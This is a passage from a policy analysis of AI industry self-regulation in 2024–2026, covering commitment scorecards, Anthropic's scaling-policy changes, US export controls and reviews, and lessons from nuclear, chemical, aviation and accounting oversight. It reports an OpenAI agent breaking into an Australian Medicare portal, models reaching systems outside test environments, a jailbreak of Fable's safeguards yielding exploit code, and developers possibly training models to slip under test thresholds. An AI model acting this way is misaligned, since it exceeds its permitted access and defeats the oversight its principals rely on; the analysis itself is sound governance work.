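Wang and colleagues checked how far the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and searched for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

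The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
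| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that matched what they already wanted to do, such as describing a model's abilities, which helps to sell it. Far fewer could show that they had given safety staff real authority or let a government examine their models. These steps can delay a product or give someone else a say in it.

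Cost does not explain every result. Helping the public understand AI is fairly cheap, yet no company earned that point. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, even though such a reward works only if people know about it. Vague wording was part of the problem. Wang and colleagues found promises such as "advancing privacy" so broad that they questioned whether such commitments mean much.

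Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe, because a description could help a thief. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The study also does not show whether companies changed their behaviour because of the promises or would have done the same without them.

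The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum has published technical guidance on how to carry out safety commitments, which may have helped. But its members include the developers of the most advanced models, who were already doing much of what the White House asked for, so membership may reflect good practice more than it causes it.

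### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader assessment twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including company documents, news reports and survey answers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and deciding for themselves how much each should count. The institute averaged their grades. In the table, "existential safety" means a company's preparations for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

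| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

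The experts found that no company had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model would help a person cause harm. Almost none had obtained a fully independent review of its safety tests. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or release a model whose risks they cannot control. Their changes are hard to reconcile with that promise, although the Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they give reasons.

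Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel behind the grades includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI, and that the institute itself has long campaigned for aggressive action. Two of the indicators give companies credit for something other than safe conduct, namely answering the institute's survey and endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

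Mistral, which publishes its model weights, told Axios that the index penalises companies that do so because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. "Open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power," it said. Its complaint about the index is reasonable for some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing a model's safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral failed to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul.

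### Anthropic withdraws its guarantee

Anthropic's change of policy is the best documented of the four retreats. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it published version 3.0, which omitted that promise.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave reasons besides pressure from competitors. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Politicians in Washington had turned toward economic growth and competitiveness. Some safeguards for future models might also be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report from the research institute RAND, which found that protecting weights against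 the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also saw that the old policy gave it a reason to understate the risks that the policy was supposed to reveal. If the company admitted that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have to pay for very costly safeguards or stop work.

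The guarantee had always had an exception. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. A footnote in the second version contained a wider exception, under which Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to mistake the policy for a binding promise, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader who replied on the discussion site LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said that the policy was binding.

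Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps the ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do. Protection against theft by state hackers is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also changed its threshold for models that can do AI research. The old threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic had promised to explain in writing how it had made such a model acceptably safe. The new one is a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic no longer promises that explanation for models at either threshold.

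In return, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. An outside expert must review a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed significant parts from the public version. Williams and Freund conclude that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

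They nevertheless came to think the change was better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the guarantee and paused, which it believed would put less careful companies in the lead. It could have kept the guarantee and used the footnote to carry on, which would have tempted it to argue that any extra risk was small. Or it could drop the guarantee and explain why. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts was harsher, saying Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

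Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody intends to keep. But the change also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept its guarantee. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it removed the most demanding part of the promise before that part took effect. The policy has kept changing, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

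### Shorter tests and incomplete reports

The evidence that OpenAI cut its testing time is weaker. Thomas gives no figures for how long the company tested before or after the reported change. Even with figures, it would be hard to call this a broken promise, because the White House and Seoul commitments require testing before release but set no minimum length. A company could cut its tests from months to days and still comply. A shorter test may also be just as good if more of it is automated.

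The Future of Life Institute's experts identified a problem with the timing of OpenAI's external testing. The company disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use". That doesn't break a promise to test before public release, but a model can cause harm while only the company's staff have access to it.

Some outside testing has continued despite competitive pressure. Gadinis reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had a month in the spring of 2026 to work with unreleased models at four companies at once.

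He also writes that every model now comes with a system card, a public document that describes what the model can do and where it fails. These documents have made far more information public than any law required in 2023, but their quality varies. Wang and colleagues found that even OpenAI, their top scorer, had not adequately reported its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no data from xAI on how well its model could do AI research. The White House fact sheet set no deadline or minimum content for these reports, so it is difficult to count a late or incomplete one as a breach.

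### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes made substantial sacrifices for safety. In April 2026, according to Gadinis, Anthropic decided that its most capable model, Mythos, was too dangerous for general release. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and had found thousands of them across almost every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, and widened access in July after the federal government agreed.

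This is the best evidence in favour of self-regulation, because Anthropic gave up sales to most customers for about three months when no law required it to. But it came only two months after the company decided to drop the guarantee. Anthropic was willing to hold back a particular model after seeing what it could do, but would no longer promise in advance to do so.

Later delays are weaker evidence because the government was involved in them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the US government, which wanted to assess the model. In June, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it.

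Companies also make smaller decisions that the public never hears about. Before Google DeepMind released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, it consulted more than 30 outside experts, and Gadinis says their advice affected the release. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled roughly 1,900 cases, 450 of them in the past year. Reviewers can take a case to the chief executive, and a committee of the board oversees the system. These numbers reflect the reviewers' workload but not how often they refused a request or demanded changes, which would be a better measure of how much the process restrains the company.

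### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

Self-regulation depends heavily on companies reporting their own failures. OpenAI has gone further than its commitments required by publishing cases in which its AI agents misbehaved. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, often with internet access. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that the company had published 19 such cases by 16 October 2026, most from May or June.

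The number is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents attempted in those months or how many incidents the company missed. A company that publishes no list may look safer than one that publishes 19 cases, so companies that disclose incidents could end up at a disadvantage. Reports also come from outside OpenAI. *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* (Moon, 2026) describes instances that came to light through outside researchers and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

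The Australian case shows how slowly self-reporting can work. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). On 18 June, it broke into a portal with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had found a way to make the server run its instructions through the public reporting interface, without a password or a private account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) pieces together what followed from press reports and OpenAI's own account:

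| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI sends a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Somebody at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
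| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government of the breach. It didn't know about the breach for about the first two months, and discovered it only through a review prompted by another incident in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face. It then waited nearly four weeks to email the government. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

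The government lost time too. It took four days to forward the email from the agency that received it to the one that deals with cyberattacks, and another week to ask OpenAI any questions. A company can keep a promise to report incidents and still achieve little if nobody in government is ready to receive the report.

A law requiring companies to report an incident within a few days of discovering it would have shortened the delay after mid-August, but not the two months before that. During those months, only the staff of OpenAI and Services Australia could have noticed the breach. OpenAI's staff weren't looking, and Services Australia's staff didn't know that an AI agent had got in. To shorten that part of the delay, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their agents while the agents are running, and somebody outside the company would have to check that they do.

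## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

AI companies have made formal safety promises only since 2023, so their record is short. Nuclear operators, chemical makers, aircraft manufacturers and accountants have written their own rules or checked their own compliance for decades, and some of these schemes have produced enough data for outsiders to judge the results.

### Nuclear power

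In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They did not intend it to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO has no legal authority over the utilities but asks more of them than the NRC requires, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

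A later presidential commission, on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO worked when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were utility staff on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week or two on the report. INPO matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors.

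Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Every year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. The utilities' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charged lower premiums to sites with good grades. No utility ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover.

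INPO also benefited from the NRC's backing. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

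The Deepwater Horizon commission gave INPO part of the credit for the nuclear industry's later safety improvements. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

The public learned less about plant safety than it might have. INPO let NRC inspectors read its plant evaluations but did not publish them. GAO found that over two years, the NRC dropped about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. One would have covered wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The NRC issued about 180 notices in the same period. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 the agency had cut back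 one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that the campaign group Public Citizen compared leaked or otherwise secret INPO reports with the NRC's public ones and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public.

The nuclear utilities had a strong motive to police one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The same motive could also lead them to hide bad news. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did.

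### Chemicals

The 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40% to 58%. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

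The association wrote six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

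King and Lenox could run the test because federal law already required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of the most dangerous kind counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry, and combined the results for each company.

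The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak, though, because it can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. Neither test found evidence that membership helped.

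The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before.

The study's models explain only a small part of the differences in how fast companies improved, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also didn't measure worker accidents or unexpected releases, which the codes covered.

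King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for protection. If careless and careful companies belong to the same programme, outsiders can't easily tell them apart, and the careless ones have less reason to improve. The Deepwater Horizon commission viewed the programme more favourably, citing research that attributed its success to pressure from executives at leading firms. The emissions data suggest that such pressure was not enough. The association later moved toward outside verification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the research had directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

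### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and publishes aviation safety requirements, and it must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. But the FAA delegates some of the checking to manufacturers, whose own employees approve technical data on the agency's behalf.

For decades, this seemed to work well. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five in the early 1990s, although flights had increased at least tenfold. In 2011, the year Boeing launched the 737 MAX, the Deepwater Horizon commission called the arrangement a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts.

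The failure developed in stages:

1. Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, the A320neo. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), this led it to cut costs and hold to its production schedule.
2. Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It assumed that pilots who did not know about the software could cope if it went wrong.
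3. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down the fact that it was new. In a passage quoted by Good Morning America, congressional investigators wrote that it did so to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.
4. Boeing employees carried out part of the certification for the FAA while working for the company that needed the certificate. FAA engineers therefore depended on Boeing to tell them which systems deserved a closer look.
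5. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, as Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports.
6. The aircraft entered service in 2017. Two of them crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA could have refused the certificate, but it did not know enough about MCAS to see why it should. The aircraft complied with the rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," said Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman. The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA as well as Boeing's errors and secrecy. The head of the FAA denied that the system was broken but agreed it could improve.

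An organisation can check its own work more reliably if the people who approve a design are not responsible for delivering it on time. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it divided responsibility among three groups. Programme managers, who answer for cost and schedule, can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a safety authority enforces the rules. As of 2011, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under that system.

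### Accounting

Accountants also began by writing their own rules. Gadinis describes how the profession's national bodies set up an international standards committee in London in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001, a new board took over, whose members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the foundation, but not the standards themselves.

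More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards. This is good evidence that governments trust the board, though it doesn't show that company accounts have become more accurate. Gadinis also wants AI companies to adopt the same design, so his account may favor it.

Oil drilling shows what can happen when the body that writes the standards keeps its ties to the industry. The American Petroleum Institute wrote technical standards, which the government often adopted as regulations, and also lobbied against stricter rules. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could already meet. When the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, federal rules contained no meaningful requirements for testing the cement meant to seal it.

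Independent accounting standards did not ensure that auditors checked companies' accounts properly. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Enron paid Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, so Andersen risked losing a valuable client if it audited honestly. Until then, American audit firms had mostly reviewed one another's work. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the private firms that still audit listed companies and can fine them or bar them from such work. The SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its rules.

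### What separated the cases

The table compares the four industries with frontier AI on the conditions that seem to matter most.

| Industry | Does one firm's failure hurt the others? | Who could step in? | What did a firm lose by being thrown out? | Who could see a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, severely | NRC, with its own inspectors | Possibly its insurance | Other utilities and the NRC; the public saw less |
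| Chemicals | Yes | Pollution regulators, but they did not enforce the codes | Little, and nobody was expelled | Anyone with the emissions data |
| Aviation | Yes, if people stop flying | FAA, but it relied on Boeing's staff | Not a club; the FAA could ground an aircraft | Boeing first, then everyone after a crash |
| Accounting | Yes, if investors stop trusting audits | SEC | After 2002, the right to audit listed companies | Often nobody until a company collapsed |
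| Frontier AI | Probably, after a large accident | Varies by country | Little | Mostly the developer |

A shared reputation explains why industries start these programmes better than it explains whether they work. Companies in both the nuclear and chemical industries shared a reputation, but only the nuclear industry's INPO seems to have changed its members' behaviour. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

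Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that AI developers share a reputation in the same way and that one catastrophe could set back the whole industry. That is plausible for a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island. After a smaller failure, though, customers may move to a rival, which would then have less reason to help prevent such failures. American utilities faced limited competition, so they had little to gain from trouble at each other's plants.

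Trout also gives a reason for developers to check one another even if they all mean well. Suppose each of six companies has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases such a model is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A joint review could catch some of those mistakes, provided the reviewers do not share a blind spot.

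The threat of intervention by a regulator probably explains more of the difference between INPO and Responsible Care. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that one of these assessments led to a shutdown. Voluntary schemes without such backing have failed badly. In 2004, the SEC began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. It ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged their exposure to falling house prices, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed". But the 737 MAX shows that legal power is not enough if the regulator depends on the company for its facts. The NRC kept its own inspectors at nuclear plants. Frontier AI in the United States has no equivalent, and even AISI in Britain needs the developer's help.

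The threat of expulsion works only if membership is worth keeping. A utility outside INPO could have lost its insurance, and an auditor barred by the oversight board loses its listed clients. But an AI company outside the Frontier Model Forum can still train and sell models, as xAI does. Thomas estimates that a compulsory body for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen members. It would be easier to notice who was cutting corners in a group that small than among 160 chemical companies, but each member would also have more power to resist the body's decisions.

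Failures must also be visible to someone who can act on them. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to publish such detailed data. AI has no comparable public record. If an AI company has gone years without a catastrophe, that may be only because its earlier models were not capable enough to cause one.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

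INPO's method depends on engineers from one company inspecting another's plant. Utilities could allow this because they used a few well-known reactor designs and had few trade secrets to lose. A federal regulator warned the Deepwater Horizon commission that offshore drilling companies might not want competitors to see their technology. AI companies guard their training methods far more closely, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn something worth billions of dollars. An AI inspectorate would therefore need mostly permanent staff, paid enough to compete with the companies they inspect.

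A nuclear plant stays in one place for decades, so an inspector can compare it with many similar plants and return two years later to check for improvement. AI companies release new models every few months. An inspection every two years would miss several generations, and experience with an old model may be a poor guide to a new one. Accountants had long experience of what honest accounts look like before they separated their standards board from the profession, but nobody has comparable experience of running highly capable AI safely.

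All four industries made their biggest reforms after a visible, serious failure. Trout argues that AI companies could act before they have an accident like Three Mile Island, and governments could press them to do so, but they would have to act without the public anger that pushed the utilities to cooperate. They would also need to move faster. INPO took a few years to set up its own inspections and, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission, gained real authority over the industry only with the Peach Bottom dismissals, nine years after its founding.

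## How the US executive has governed frontier AI without a statute

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but the Trump administration had delayed models from two companies and persuaded six to sign a safety pledge. It used an executive order, existing export controls and requests that companies could in theory refuse.

### The order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April alarmed officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, who was about to leave the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model's hacking ability. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the event because he feared the text would weaken America's lead over China. He signed a similar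 order on 2 June without a ceremony. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the plan to a Food and Drug Administration for AI, but the May draft and the final order both ruled out compulsory licences.

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities.
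2. The NSA's director decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

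Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although many press reports describe them as a wait before public release. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for 20 days, the public would wait 50 days.

The order's tests measure only cyber ability, so it covers one of the three main dangers of frontier AI. A company that stays out faces no penalty, and a company that takes part can't use the order to sue if the review overruns, because a standard clause denies anyone enforceable rights under it. Another clause left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and those powers became important ten days later.

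Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Londono, the Cato Institute analyst, called it a step in the right direction but told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the classified criteria, and that the public, which can usually comment on federal standards, gets no chance to comment on these criteria.

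### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

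The directive gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to weaker models that remained on the market. Several found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it tried on the exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration.

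If those tests are right, the controls did little to keep the reported ability away from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Officials also had only three days after the release to judge whether a small gap in the safeguards signaled a larger one.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable returned the next day.

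In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard.

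Part of that standard would be a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily could somebody else find it?

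The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. With a shared scale, both sides could have argued in June about more than their general impressions. But the companies would be writing the measure that governments might use to decide when to act against them, so someone independent would need to check it.

Anthropic objected to the procedure more than to government control. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Kahn reports that some observers saw the directive as punishment. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball,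 who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, could not tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or reflected an extreme concern for national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by emphasising how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said the company had chosen to describe its product "as a munition in every press release".

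### The request to OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, a family of models that includes Sol, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners received GPT-5.6 at first, and that the request went beyond the voluntary review in the June order.

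OpenAI complied but said this was not how it preferred to release models. Sol had not reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability under OpenAI's own safety framework, Fortune (2026) reports. The NSA's threshold did not exist yet, because the agencies were still within their 60 days. The government was therefore asking for a restriction without a standard OpenAI could check its model against, and the company told reporters so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

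CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared a wide release in early July, and OpenAI launched on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, whose technical abilities he called "impressive". His remark is good evidence that the review affected the product. But he didn't identify the changes, so outsiders can't judge whether they made the model safer or would be worth requiring of every developer.

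OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order after its own. The companies' reactions may partly explain the difference. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. After seeing a rival lose its best model for 18 days, a company may not feel free to refuse the next request. The Information described such staggered releases as a "new normal" for companies with powerful new models.

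### The unpublished testing framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days later, officials reviewed a draft of the testing framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. It was unclear whether the draft was final.

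Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". There is a case for keeping the details of the tests secret. If developers know the exact questions in a hacking test, they can train a model to score below the threshold without making it any safer, and a description of the tests could give attackers ideas. Neither reason justifies hiding the procedure, including how long officials take, what they do after a worrying result and whether they treat all companies alike. Without that information, Congress and the public can't tell whether a release followed a serious review or a quick conversation.

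### The September accord

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cases in which their models had reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have four layers of control over its frontier models:

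1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent the model from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

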